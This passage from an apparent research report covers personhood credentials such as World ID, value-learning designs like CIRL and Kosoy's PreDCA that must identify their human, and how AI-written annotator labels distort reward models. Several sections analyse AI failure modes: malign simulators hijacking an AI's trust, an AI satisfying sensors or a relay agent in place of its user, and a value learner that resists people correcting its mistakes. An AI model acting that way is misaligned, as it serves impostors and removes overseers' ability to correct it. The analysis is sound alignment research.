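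The process starts with enrolment. Suppose Maria applies to a government office, which checks that she is a real person and has not enrolled before. It could use an identity document, a biometric measurement, or a "web of trust", in which people who have already enrolled vouch for her. With a web of trust, though, she might get a second credential through a different circle of friends. At least one part of the check should depend on something that happened offline. Maria need not appear in person if she has a passport she had to collect in person.

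Maria's phone then creates two linked numbers, a public key and a private key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid credentials, and the private key stays on her phone. The issuer can record that she has enrolled with her passport number without recording which public key is hers. If she applies again, the issuer will recognise the passport and refuse.

When Maria joins an online forum, her phone proves that it holds a private key matching some public key on the list. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The forum can verify that she has a valid credential without being able to identify which one.

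The forum also needs to know whether she has already opened an account. Her phone combines her credential with the forum's identity to calculate a number called a nullifier. This number is the same each time she visits the forum, so the forum can limit her to one account and enforce a ban. Her nullifier at a dating site is different, so the two sites cannot link her accounts through the credential, even if they share their records with the issuer. They may still recognise her through her browser or other tracking.

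Revoking a credential is harder to reconcile with privacy. If someone steals Maria's phone, the issuer should cancel her credential, but it may have deliberately kept no record of which one is hers. She could cancel it with a back-up code, or the issuer could keep encrypted identifying information for this purpose. The issuer could also make every credential expire quickly, so that the thief soon loses access. But replacing credentials too readily would let dishonest people collect several.

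Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, each giving at most one credential to a person. Maria could then choose an issuer she trusts, and would not lose access to everything if one refused her. With three issuers, she could open three accounts on a website that accepts all three. This weakens the limit but still makes thousands of attempts much harder. If the website allowed three tries per credential, five thousand attempts would require 1,667 credentials, and therefore at least 556 people.

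### World ID

The largest working example is World ID, formerly part of Worldcoin. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, was co-founded by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The paper proposing personhood credentials had two people who worked at OpenAI among its lead authors, but it says that it does not endorse World ID.

To get the strongest form of World ID, a person visits a spherical scanner called the Orb. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* reproduces the developer's account of the process. The Orb photographs the person's eyes and face and turns the iris pattern into a code, which it uses to check that the person has not enrolled before. It then encrypts the images, sends them to the person's phone and deletes its own copies.

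The company told Fortune (2025) that it stores no personal or biometric data. But checking for duplicates requires some lasting trace of the people who enrolled earlier. Much of the legal dispute over World ID is about whether that trace still counts as personal data.

Published figures for World ID's size vary because many people open an account without having an Orb scan their eyes. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* reports 26.1 million accounts in April 2025, of which 12.35 million belonged to people who had been scanned. By July 2026, more than 39 million people had joined and Orbs had verified more than 18 million, according to Eightco (2026), an investor in the project.

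In 2026, World moved into everyday services. *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (Axios, 2026) describes a trial on the dating app Tinder that was expanding from Japan to the United States, and a product that reserves concert tickets for verified people. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) reports that the foundation then raised the money by selling its cryptocurrency. In September it released free software for zero-knowledge proofs. Developers can also use the software for age checks, according to *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026).

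A World ID does not always mean an Orb has scanned the holder. Services can choose to accept a selfie or a government document instead. Adler and colleagues warn that AI can increasingly fake selfie checks, so a service that accepts one loses much of the protection the Orb was meant to provide. In October, World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that its "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb.

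Regulators have objected mainly to how World collects and handles data. Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to halt temporarily in March 2024, after complaints that it was processing people's data, especially minors', without proper consent. The country's High Court refused to lift the order, according to JURIST's *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency’s decision to temporarily halt Worldcoin* (2024). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists Brazil, Kenya and South Korea among the other countries that have investigated the project.

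In December 2024, the Bavarian regulator found that World's identification procedure did not comply with EU data protection law and ordered World to set up a lawful way of deleting data, Euronews (2024) reports. World appealed and, according to Biometric Update, wants a court to decide whether its technology makes the data legally anonymous. If it does, World can keep checking for duplicates without holding what the law considers personal data. If it doesn't, people can demand that World erase their data, and might then be able to enrol a second time. The ruling could therefore affect how well World can limit each person to one credential.

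World nevertheless began scanning people in Rome in January 2026 and planned to return to Spain. On 13 February, days before the Barcelona relaunch was due, the Spanish authority warned that the scans could break the law. PPC Land stresses that the warning was a precaution and that the authority had not fined World or found that it had broken the law.

### Exclusion and surveillance

A website that requires a credential rejects everyone without one. Adler and colleagues note that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and that refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep one. Nearly everyone has an iris to scan, but few people have used an Orb. Axios cites a figure of about 1.1 million World ID users in North America. Even if all of them were American adults, a US pollster who accepted only World ID would turn away more than 99% of the population.

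This is a reason to make credentials optional and to accept several kinds. But even an optional credential can put pressure on people who don't want one, because if most honest users show a credential, anyone without one may be treated as a probable bot. Adler and colleagues also worry that a hostile government could silence critics by denying them credentials.

The issuer could also secretly give itself extra credentials and use them to run fake people. The privacy that protects Maria would also protect these fakes, because a website could not check who was behind a credential. Outsiders can inspect published designs and audit the issuer, but they would struggle to confirm that every scanner matches the design. Proof by origin therefore replaces some of the uncertainty about behaviour with a need to trust the issuer.

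### Who is acting now

A genuine credential can also be obtained by someone other than the person it was issued to. In 2023, people in China, where Worldcoin did not operate, were reportedly buying iris scans from residents of Cambodia and Kenya for as little as $30. CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* adds that the company considered the sale of already verified World IDs the main problem.

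Adler and colleagues expect a limit of one credential per person to make credentials harder to buy, because sellers would give up their only one and lose access to services. That argument is weak for someone who needs money now and uses none of those services. The privacy group EPIC quotes a worker at a Nairobi bus terminal who was interested in an Orb scan because life was hard and he or she would be paid.

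Whether the price protects a service depends on how much a fake person is worth to the buyer. At the 2023 price of $30 each, credentials for a million fake accounts would cost $30 million, and the buyer might not find enough sellers. A political campaign that wanted to distort a poll would need far fewer. Westwood calculated that changing the leader in a national poll would take at most 52 fake respondents, whose credentials would cost $1,560.

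Theft is easier to limit than sale, because the victim wants the credential back. An issuer can require the holder to prove their identity again periodically, and a service can compare the holder's face with the one recorded at enrolment. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes a new World product for banks that combines its credential with checks that a living person is present. These checks also make it harder to use a bought credential without the seller's help. They do not protect someone whose employer or abuser forces them to look into the camera, because the right person is present.

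Delegation gets around all these defences because the credential stays with its rightful holder. Velez's store manager could show his own World ID and then let his agent take the survey. A person who plans to delegate is as likely to have a credential as one who plans to answer in person, so showing it has a likelihood ratio of 1 for whether the manager or his agent is writing the answers.

Some services would need only proof that a real person is behind an agent. Adler and colleagues suggest linking agents to their owners' credentials, so that a marketplace could ban the owner of a cheating agent without learning the owner's name. Axios reports that World is working with the technology companies Okta and Vercel on ways to show that a person approved an AI system's action. This could help a bank that wants a customer's consent before an agent makes a payment, but it would not help a pollster,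 because someone can approve a finished questionnaire without reading it.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a service may struggle to notice when a verified user hands an account to an agent, and they suggest looking for signs such as activity at all hours of the day. The credential proves that a person enrolled, but not that the same person is acting now, so a service that forbids delegation still needs a behavioural test, with the limits that apply to any such test. The credential makes that test more useful by limiting how many accounts one person can open and by making it harder for people who are caught to return.

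## Value-learning designs that must pick out the human

Value learning means designing an AI system to infer what people want from their behaviour or judgments and to act on it. If such a system mistook a program for a person, it could work towards the program's goals. Any value-learning design has to settle whose behaviour the system should learn from, and the best-known one settles this in advance.

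### A game with a known human

An AI system that uses inverse reinforcement learning watches someone act and infers which goals would explain the behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives two reasons why this is not enough to make a robot helpful. First, a robot that adopted its owner's goals would want coffee for itself in the morning, but it should want its owner to have some. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because the robot never sees where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot is still on the hotplate.

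The proposed game has two players, a human H and a robot R. At the start, H learns the value of θ, which describes what H wants, while R knows only how probable each possible θ is. On every turn, both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The robot therefore gains by working out θ, and the human gains by teaching the robot.

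In one version, the players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to H, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. H goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If H ignored the robot, H would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that H much prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If H makes one of each instead, those are worth 1.00, which is 0.04 less. But a robot that expects to be taught will conclude that H is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

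The robot in this game is uncertain only about θ. The rules tell it who H is, and it sees every action H takes.

### When the robot has to find the human

A real robot receives keystrokes and camera images, and it may not know who produced them. Suppose its owner values each paperclip at 0.9 and each staple at 0.1. If a browser agent at the owner's computer makes two staples, a robot that follows the rules of the game will attribute them to the owner and make 90 more. Those staples are worth 9 to the owner, while 90 paperclips would have been worth 81.

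The robot could allow for doubt about who made the staples. After seeing two staples, it should make 90 more only if the probability that the owner made them is above about 20%. Otherwise it should make 50 of each item. This threshold assumes that every θ was equally likely beforehand and that another agent's choice carries no information about the owner's preferences. A test for humanness could help the robot estimate that probability, but only if the designer has given the robot a model in which someone other than H might be acting.

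The boundary between H and the rest of the world is also unclear. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want), asks whether a person's outputs are muscle contractions or signals at the surface of the brain, and whether inner speech counts. Even if people define the boundary clearly, the AI may learn a different one. If engineers attach sensors to a person's muscles, the AI may learn to treat the sensors as the person. It could then satisfy its "human" by sending signals to the sensors itself.

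### Many humans

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending their game to a robot that serves a group whose members want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* works out such an extension. The robot infers each person's reward and combines the results by a fixed rule, such as maximising the sum of everyone's rewards or the reward of whoever is worst off.

With one human, both players want the same outcome, so the human has no reason to mislead the robot. With several, each person gains by pulling the robot towards their own preferences. A voting theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard limits what a designer can do about this. If the robot's later actions matter much more to people than what they do while teaching it, only two kinds of non-random rule give everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. One kind restricts the robot to two possible courses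 of action, and the other lets a single person decide.

In one experiment, two simulated people each demonstrated a path on a small grid, and a robot learned from both. When the first person cared only about a feature of the grid that did not matter to the second, the second did better by demonstrating a path that misrepresented their own preferences. People have less reason to mislead the robot if they control a real machine while they teach, because a dishonest choice then has a downside for them. No test of whether an agent is human would catch this behaviour, since the person misleading the robot is human.

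Impostors make the problem worse. Suppose 1,000 people and 100,000 copies of a program try to teach a robot, and its test for humans rejects 5% of the people and accepts 1% of the programs. The robot will learn from 950 people and 1,000 programs. If it adds up everyone's rewards, the programs will have just over half the weight. The rule that protects the worst-off is even more vulnerable. A single impostor that gets no reward from anything except its favourite outcome can force the robot to choose that outcome, as long as every real person gets at least a little reward from it.

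### Telling agents from other things

Before an AI system can test whether something is human, it has to find the things that have goals. In "Agents and Devices" (2018), Laurent Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to compare two explanations of a thing's behaviour, that it is a device responding to inputs in a fixed way or an agent pursuing a goal. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in "Discovering Agents" (2022), define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects. If someone rewired a heater so that its "on" switch cooled the room, a person would soon stop pressing the switch, but a simple thermostat would keep turning the heater on.

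Kosoy measures how well an agent pursues a particular goal:

g = −log<sub>2</sub>(probability that a random policy does at least as well as the agent)

A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. Suppose a woman comes to ten forks in a path and always takes the turn that leads to the shop. Someone who turned at random would do as well one time in 1,024, so g is 10 bits. Kosoy subtracts the number of bits needed to describe the goal. If "reach the shop" takes 4 bits, the score is 6. The goal "take exactly these ten turns" fits the woman's behaviour equally well, but it takes 10 bits to describe, so it scores zero. Without the subtraction, even a stone would count as an excellent agent, with the goal of doing whatever it does. The goal with the best score is also the AI's best guess at what the agent wants.

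One objection is that a long enough record of behaviour would contain more bits than a description of the person's whole brain. The best-scoring goal might then be "do exactly what this brain would do", which would be useless to an assistant. Kosoy's later definitions address this by making simple policies more likely in the random draw. Then g can't be much larger than the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, so the goal of copying the brain can't raise g much above the length of the brain's description.

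Measures of agency would pick out dogs and chess programs as well as people, so a value learner also needs a way to tell which agents are human.

### Kosoy's precursors

PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance"), which Kosoy proposed in 2022, is the clearest example of a value-learning design that depends on recognising humans. The AI considers many hypotheses about the universe, each describing it from the outside, with the AI as one part of it. For each hypothesis, the AI works out which programs are running, where a program can be a human mind as well as a piece of software. Roughly, a program is running if the universe would look different had the program's output been different.

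In the first step, the AI looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing. The engineer who switched it on is a precursor, because the engineer could, for example, have gone home early and left it off. So are the cleaner who could have unplugged the computer and a dog that could have chewed through the cable. The definition also includes people who lived long before the AI, such as the engineer's great-grandmother, who could have had no children.

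The definition gives no usable answer if a hypothesis makes it certain that the engineer switches on the AI, because supposing otherwise contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests also considering what would happen if the engineer did not switch it on under vaguer versions of the hypothesis, which leave that possibility open.

*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* raises a more basic problem with the test for running programs. Suppose one program searches for a proof that a mathematical system is consistent, and another searches for a contradiction in it. If one succeeds, the other must fail, so changing the output of either would change a universe in which only one of them was running. The test detects which outputs the universe contains information about, and these can include the outputs of programs that nobody has run. If the critique is right, Ned Block's stored list of everything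 Aunt Bertha would say might count as running Aunt Bertha's program.

### Why the AI might find an impostor among its makers

PreDCA has to classify its precursors partly because some hypotheses may contain dangerous precursors. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained the danger to Filan using the example of an ordinary AI that describes the world from its own point of view. The laws of physics may be simple, but the AI also needs very complicated rules to get from particles to the pixels in its camera.

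Suppose that intelligent beings in some simpler universe want to influence ours. They simulate our AI and write its inputs in a place that is easy to describe in their physics. An AI that prefers simple hypotheses may find "I am in that simulation" simpler than "I am on Earth, looking through this camera". If each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's starting probability, a description 100 bits shorter makes the simulation about 10<sup>30</sup> times as probable at the outset. The simulation can match everything the AI has seen, so the evidence doesn't count against it. The simulators could then exploit the AI's trust by making it expect good results from an action they want it to take.

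This can happen even if the simulators don't exist, as long as the AI gives a high probability to the hypothesis that it is in their simulation. Under that hypothesis, the simulators are precursors because they could have decided not to run the simulation, so an AI that served all its precursors would serve them too.

### The missing classifier

In the second step, the AI therefore sorts its precursors into three groups. It should classify humans as benign. It should classify animals and earlier AI systems as irrelevant, because they belong to the real past but are not the agents it should serve. In most of the simulation hypotheses, it should classify at least one agent as malign. The AI discards any hypothesis that contains a malign precursor.

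Kosoy listed several cues the AI could use for this classification. One is the agent's intelligence, measured by g, together with its computing resources, since beings who can simulate our world would presumably have far more computing power than a person. Others are a very rough model of humans based on neuroscience and what people know about other AI systems. But Kosoy named the feasibility of a good enough classifier as one of the proposal's main weaknesses, and had no concrete plan for building one because it would need knowledge from outside computer science.

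Unlike a pollster, the AI would classify a program within a hypothesis, so it could consider what the agent would do in any situation as well as what it has done. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* argues that a model of human cognition would still have to be very precise to work, because the AI searches an enormous range of hypotheses and some will contain simulators that closely resemble humans. The classifier can use only features of how the agent's mind computes, since identifying its physical features would require solving another open problem. A simulator with the mind of an ordinary person would therefore pass, just as a perfect simulation passes any behavioural test.

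Classifying a real person as malign could be worse than the same kind of mistake in an ordinary test, because even one such error makes the AI discard the hypothesis that describes the real world. If there were a billion human precursors, and the classifier had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of misjudging each of them, it would have a 63% chance of discarding that hypothesis. A designer could raise the classifier's threshold for calling anyone malign, but it would then miss more of the simulators.

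In the third step, the AI infers the goals of the human precursors, combines them and acts on the result. Kosoy suggests two ways to combine goals across hypotheses. The AI could put them on a common scale and add them up, or hold a kind of vote in which more probable hypotheses count for more.

### Finding the user by a causal loop

Kosoy soon suggested a way to narrow the search to one person, the AI's user, and in 2023 made it central to a revised design called Physicalist Superimitation, later renamed Computational Superimitation. "Superimitation" means pursuing another agent's goals more effectively than that agent can. For simplicity, the design assumes a single user.

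The AI starts up in a room with the user, who can see everything it displays, while a camera lets the AI see much of what the user does. The AI and the user quickly affect each other's actions. No other agent should be in such a tight feedback loop with the AI so early in its history.

The AI can measure the loop by estimating how much its actions would reveal to each agent if it chose those actions at random. If it displays one of 16 symbols at random, a user who reads the screen gains 4 bits of information. Someone in the corridor who can hear only the beep that accompanies half the symbols gains 1 bit. A person in another city gains nothing until the news arrives. The AI can measure influence in the other direction the same way, but less completely, because a camera doesn't record every signal in the user's brain. In the earlier version of this idea, the user is roughly the precursor whose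 loop with the AI closes soonest.

This is a form of proof by origin. The AI only has to decide whether the user stands in the right causal relation to it, not whether the user thinks like a human. The AI discards any hypothesis that doesn't contain exactly one such agent.

The AI will serve whichever agent is in the loop, so Kosoy warns that the room must contain no other agent that meets the threshold for agency. Kosoy compares the danger to *The Fly*, in which a scientist's machine merges him with an insect. A browser agent that relayed messages between the user and the AI could be mistaken for the user, because it would receive each message first and might have the tighter loop. A thief who got into the room first would also pass the test, which doesn't check whether the person at the terminal is supposed to be there.

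### Creating or changing the user

An AI that has to satisfy people might make its task easier by creating new people with simple wishes or by changing the wishes of existing people. Both designs are meant to remove the benefit of doing so.

A person the AI creates could not have prevented the AI from existing, so that person is not a precursor. Kosoy kept the precursor requirement when adding the causal loop, because otherwise the AI could create an agent and put it in the user's place. The AI also infers goals from the user as they were before it began to have an influence, so persuading or drugging the user afterwards would not change what the AI is trying to achieve.

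Although the design counts only the past, it covers what the user would have done in other situations as well as what they actually did, because it treats a person as a program that determines both. But the AI has to work out that program from evidence available in the present, and someone could destroy records of the user's life or plant false ones. One reply is that destruction and forgery leave traces, which a sufficiently capable AI would notice. Nobody has shown how much of a person's past it could recover this way.

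Ignoring later changes has a drawback, because people also change their minds for good reasons. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, including interaction with technology, rather than having fixed ones. If a user learned something important a week after the AI started, the AI would still serve the preferences the user had at the start. It would respect the later change of mind if the user had wanted that at the start. But if the AI had inferred this wish incorrectly, the user could not correct the error just by changing their mind.

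### A simulator in the user's place

The causal loop makes the simulators' task harder. A simulation that fools the AI must reproduce everything the AI can see, including the user's responses to the AI. The simulators therefore can't weaken the loop between the user and the AI, and can only add a loop of their own. The hypothesis then has two users, so the AI discards it.

This defence can fail if the simulator fools the AI with a crude imitation of the user. The imitation might look right on camera without containing enough of a mind to count as an agent. The simulator would then be the only user in the hypothesis, and the AI would adopt its goals. Kosoy doubts that such an imitation would fool the AI for long, but suggests that the detector could also accept rough copies of the user, so that the hypothesis would again have two users. This looser standard could also lead the AI to find a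 second user in the hypothesis that describes the real world.

Kosoy hopes to prove a theorem that rules out such hypotheses altogether. Kosoy told Filan that an ordinary AI can conclude that it is in a simulation even though its user, who sees the same evidence from another angle, would not. They can disagree because each describes the world from its own point of view. Kosoy conjectures that they would come to agree if both described the world from the outside. A simulation detailed enough to fool the AI would have to contain the user too, so the user should find it just as plausible. The AI would then settle only on hypotheses that the user could also accept, with the user in the right place.

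The conjecture was unproven in 2023, and its assumptions may not hold. The AI and the user would have to start with similar expectations about the world, and the user would have to reason roughly as the theory says an agent should. The AI and the user may also need similar goals. That would make the argument circular, because the conjecture is supposed to help show that the AI acquires the user's goals.

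In its original form, the theory behind the design could give only positive value to running a program, so an AI could not treat someone's suffering as something to prevent, even if the user wanted less suffering in the world. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes this restriction by changing how the AI works out which programs are running, which lets the theory represent more of what a user wants. The paper does not provide the missing classifier or prove that simulators can't take the user's place.

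### What each error costs

In a value learner, a false acceptance gives weight to an impostor's goals, and a false rejection leaves out a person's interests. The damage from either error depends on the design. The cooperative game has no built-in test for whether an agent is human, so its row in the table assumes that a designer has added one.

| Design | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
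| Cooperative game with one human | The robot serves the impostor | The robot ignores what its owner does |
| Robot that adds up many people's rewards | The impostor counts as much as a person | The person counts for nothing |
| PreDCA | The impostor's goals join the total | The person counts for nothing, or the AI discards the true hypothesis |
| Causal loop with one user | The impostor replaces the user, or the AI finds two users and discards the hypothesis | The AI finds no user and discards the true hypothesis |

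An AI that discards the true hypothesis may keep acting. It would then plan for a world that doesn't exist and serve whatever users it believed were there.

A powerful value learner might not allow people to correct a classification mistake, whereas a pollster can delete a bad response after discovering it. Kosoy acknowledges that once PreDCA's AI is confident it has classified its precursors correctly, it will defer to its users only as far as the goals it has inferred require. A person it had excluded would have no way to contest the decision. Kosoy suggests that better tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning could reduce this risk, since people might then find the error before the AI acted on it.

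Designers usually choose a threshold by comparing the harms of false acceptance and false rejection, but that is difficult here. With one user and one powerful AI, either error could be disastrous. With many people, a single false acceptance may do little harm if the AI adds up rewards, but a consistent bias against one group would remove that group's interests from everything the AI does.

### Whose values should count

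Better recognition would not solve the problem for some people, because it is unclear how an AI should learn from them or whether the design is meant to include them.

Infants are human, but their behaviour reveals little about what they want. In a common model of value learning, also used in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, people choose an action with a probability proportional to e<sup>β × reward</sup>, where β measures how reliably they act on their preferences. If one of two toys has a reward 1 higher than the other, someone with a β of 1 picks it 73% of the time, so each choice is modest evidence of what that person likes. Someone with a β of 0.1 picks it 52% of the time, so each choice is almost no evidence. An AI that assumed an adult's β would read preferences into an infant's random movements. With the right β, it would learn very little and have to rely on its initial assumptions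 about what infants need.

PreDCA may also leave infants out for a different reason. A newborn on another continent probably could not have prevented the AI from existing, and a child born after the AI started certainly could not. Neither would be a precursor, however well the classifier recognised humans, so their interests would count only because earlier people cared about them. In the version with one user, everyone else's interests depend on how much that user cares about them. Kosoy leaves the extension to groups for later work.

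An injury can leave a person unable to show what they want. Someone who is fully conscious but can move only their eyes would fail most of the tests of movement and timing in this report. A design that looks for the program behind the behaviour could in principle do better, since paralysis does not remove the program. But a rough model of the human brain would probably describe a healthy one, so a design that relied on it might reject a person whose brain works differently. An AI might also mistake a symptom, such as difficulty giving up an old rule, for a preference. For a person with dementia, the designer must decide which part of the person's past to use. The person's values at 50 may differ from their values on the day the AI starts, and recognising the person correctly does not determine which should take priority.

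Whether it is an error to accept a brain emulation depends on the designer's philosophy. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* treats a person as a computation that remains the same person whether it runs in a brain or on a supercomputer. On that view, an emulation of Maria that existed before the AI is a legitimate precursor, so accepting it is correct. A designer who thinks that only living humans should count would call this a false acceptance, and would need evidence of a living body, which analysis of the computation alone cannot supply.

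If a robot adds up the rewards of every agent it accepts, someone with a million copies of one emulation has a million votes. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* notes that Kosoy's framework does not define how many times a computation is running. The framework may therefore avoid this problem, since identical copies would add nothing. But copies stop being identical as soon as they have different experiences, so a designer who wants each person to count once must decide whether two copies that have lived apart for a year are one person or two.

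## What misclassified sources do to learned preferences

PreDCA and the cooperative game are mainly theoretical, but AI companies already train chatbots with a simpler form of value learning, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A paid annotator reads a question and two possible answers and picks the better one. The developer records this choice as a preference label and uses many of these labels to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If some of the labels come from another chatbot, the reward model learns that chatbot's preferences along with people's.

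### From choices to rewards

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and which Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply to chatbots:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. If A has a reward of 3 and B has a reward of 1, annotators should choose A 88% of the time. Training estimates the rewards from the choices. If annotators choose A 80% of the time, the estimated rewards differ by ln 4, or about 1.39.

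The developer then trains the chatbot to raise its reward, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. In theory, this training multiplies the odds that the chatbot gives answer A rather than B by e<sup>(r(A) − r(B))/β</sup>, where β is the strength of the penalty. With a β of 1, a reward gap of 1.39 makes the odds four times as high.

The formula does not account for who supplied a label. An annotator who copies a chatbot's choice changes the rewards as much as one who thinks carefully about both answers, so the company has to identify the humans before training starts.

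### How often annotators use AI

Annotators often earn a fixed sum per task, so handing the work to a chatbot can raise their hourly pay. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, checked whether workers on MTurk were doing this in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. They paid workers $1 to summarise a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words. The detector GPTZero caught only 6 of 10 summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT, so the researchers trained their own classifier on ChatGPT's summaries and on human summaries written before its release.

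The classifier attributed 21 of 46 summaries (46%) to a language model at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. With so few summaries, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 20% to 61%. The workers' keystrokes supported the result. The classifier labelled all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything as human. Most of the summaries it attributed to AI contained pasted text that did not come from the abstract.

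Veselovsky, Ribeiro and four co-authors, including Prolific's Andrew Gordon, repeated the task on Prolific in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025). They estimated that about 35% of 161 workers had used AI. They then tested ways to prevent it with 720 workers. Asking workers directly not to use a language model, and showing the abstract as an image that they couldn't copy, cut the estimated rate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking them to use their own words made almost no difference.

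Confessions were an unreliable measure of ChatGPT use. Of 31 workers who had finished impossibly fast or pasted in traces of ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted using it. Preventive measures can also make the remaining AI use harder to find, since a company that blocks pasting can no longer use pasted text as evidence.

More recent figures are difficult to compare. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI use, most often because of an AI-like style or very fast work. Seventeen of the 44 had rejected submissions, and six had kept the suspect answers without marking them. These figures count researchers, so they don't show what share of the answers was affected. Sehgal and colleagues found ChatGPT use in only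 1% of the Prolific submissions they examined. People may be unusually tempted to delegate summarising an abstract, which probably explains much of the gap.

Companies that train chatbots have this problem too. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that multiple contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to train OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) adds that the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for AI use. Neither report gives the share of contractors who use AI. Companies may also struggle to measure it, because a contractor who only chooses between two answers writes no text for a detector to check.

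### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose 35% of a company's labels come from non-human agents, as in the summarising studies, and its detector has a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 5%. Of 10,000 labels, the detector accepts 350 of the 3,500 non-human ones and 6,175 of the 6,500 human ones. Non-human labels then make up 350 of the remaining 6,525, or about 5.4%.

That is a large improvement for losing 325 human labels. The tradeoff is much worse if AI use is as rare as Sehgal and colleagues found, because the company would then discard more than five human labels for every AI label it caught.

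The loss of human labels matters most when it is concentrated in one group. Suppose a group supplies 10% of the human labels and the detector rejects 40% of them, perhaps because these annotators must explain their choices in a second language. It rejects only 1% of everyone else's. Of 10,000 human labels, 600 of the group's 1,000 remain, along with 8,910 of the other 9,000, so the group's share falls from 10% to about 6.3%. The overall false rejection rate is 4.9%, so this could be the same detector that cut the non-human share to 5.4%.

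This changes what the reward model learns. Suppose the group chooses a plainly worded answer over an elaborate one 90% of the time, and the others choose it 46% of the time. The plain answer wins 50.4% of comparisons before filtering and 48.8% after, so the reward model ranks the elaborate answer higher. Filtering can change which answer ranks higher only on closely divided questions, but it shifts the percentages on every question where the group and the others differ.

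As a result, the data can look better to an engineer who treats agreement as a sign of quality. On a question where the others choose the plain answer only 20% of the time, two randomly chosen labels agree 61% of the time before filtering and 63% afterwards. If the company knows who belongs to the group, it can give their remaining labels more weight. That restores the group's share, but it restores their preferences only if the members who passed the detector resemble those who didn't.

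### How much damage bad labels do

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the effect of bad labels by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in part of a public preference dataset from Anthropic. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion, and measured signal strength as the average gap between the rewards for the better and worse answers. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved this gap for the smaller model, and swapping 32.6% halved it for the larger one.

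The damage barely showed in the usual check, the reward models' accuracy at picking the better answer, which fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped. The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain why. If people choose answer A over B 80% of the time, swapping 10% of labels at random lowers A's share to 74% and the reward gap from 1.39 to 1.05. Swapping 22% halves the gap, which lies between Wu's two results. But A stays ahead until half the labels are swapped, so the reward model still ranks the answers correctly.

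A smaller gap gives the chatbot a weaker push towards the better answer. The developer could undo this by halving β if every gap shrank by half, but in practice the gaps shrink unevenly. Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 questions, then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the selection helped. With 50% swapped, it was no better than picking at random, yet the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. A developer who watched only those scores would think the training was working.

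Labels copied from an AI err in a consistent direction, unlike random swaps. Xia and colleagues note that AI judges are known to prefer longer answers, answers that come first, and answers from models like themselves. Suppose people choose a concise answer over a long one 60% of the time, but an AI judge does so only 10% of the time. The table shows how often the concise answer wins when a share of the labels is swapped at random, and when the same share comes from the AI instead.

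| Share of labels affected | Random swaps | Copied from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 58% | 55% |
| 20% | 56% | 50% |
| 35% | 53% | 42.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 35% |

Random swaps make people's preference for the concise answer look weaker. Once more than 20% of the labels come from the AI, the reward model learns the opposite preference. Collecting more labels helps against random swaps, because the errors average out and a small majority becomes easier to see, but with the AI's labels it only measures the wrong preference more precisely. With the 5.4% of AI labels that remained after detection, the concise answer would still win 57% of the time.

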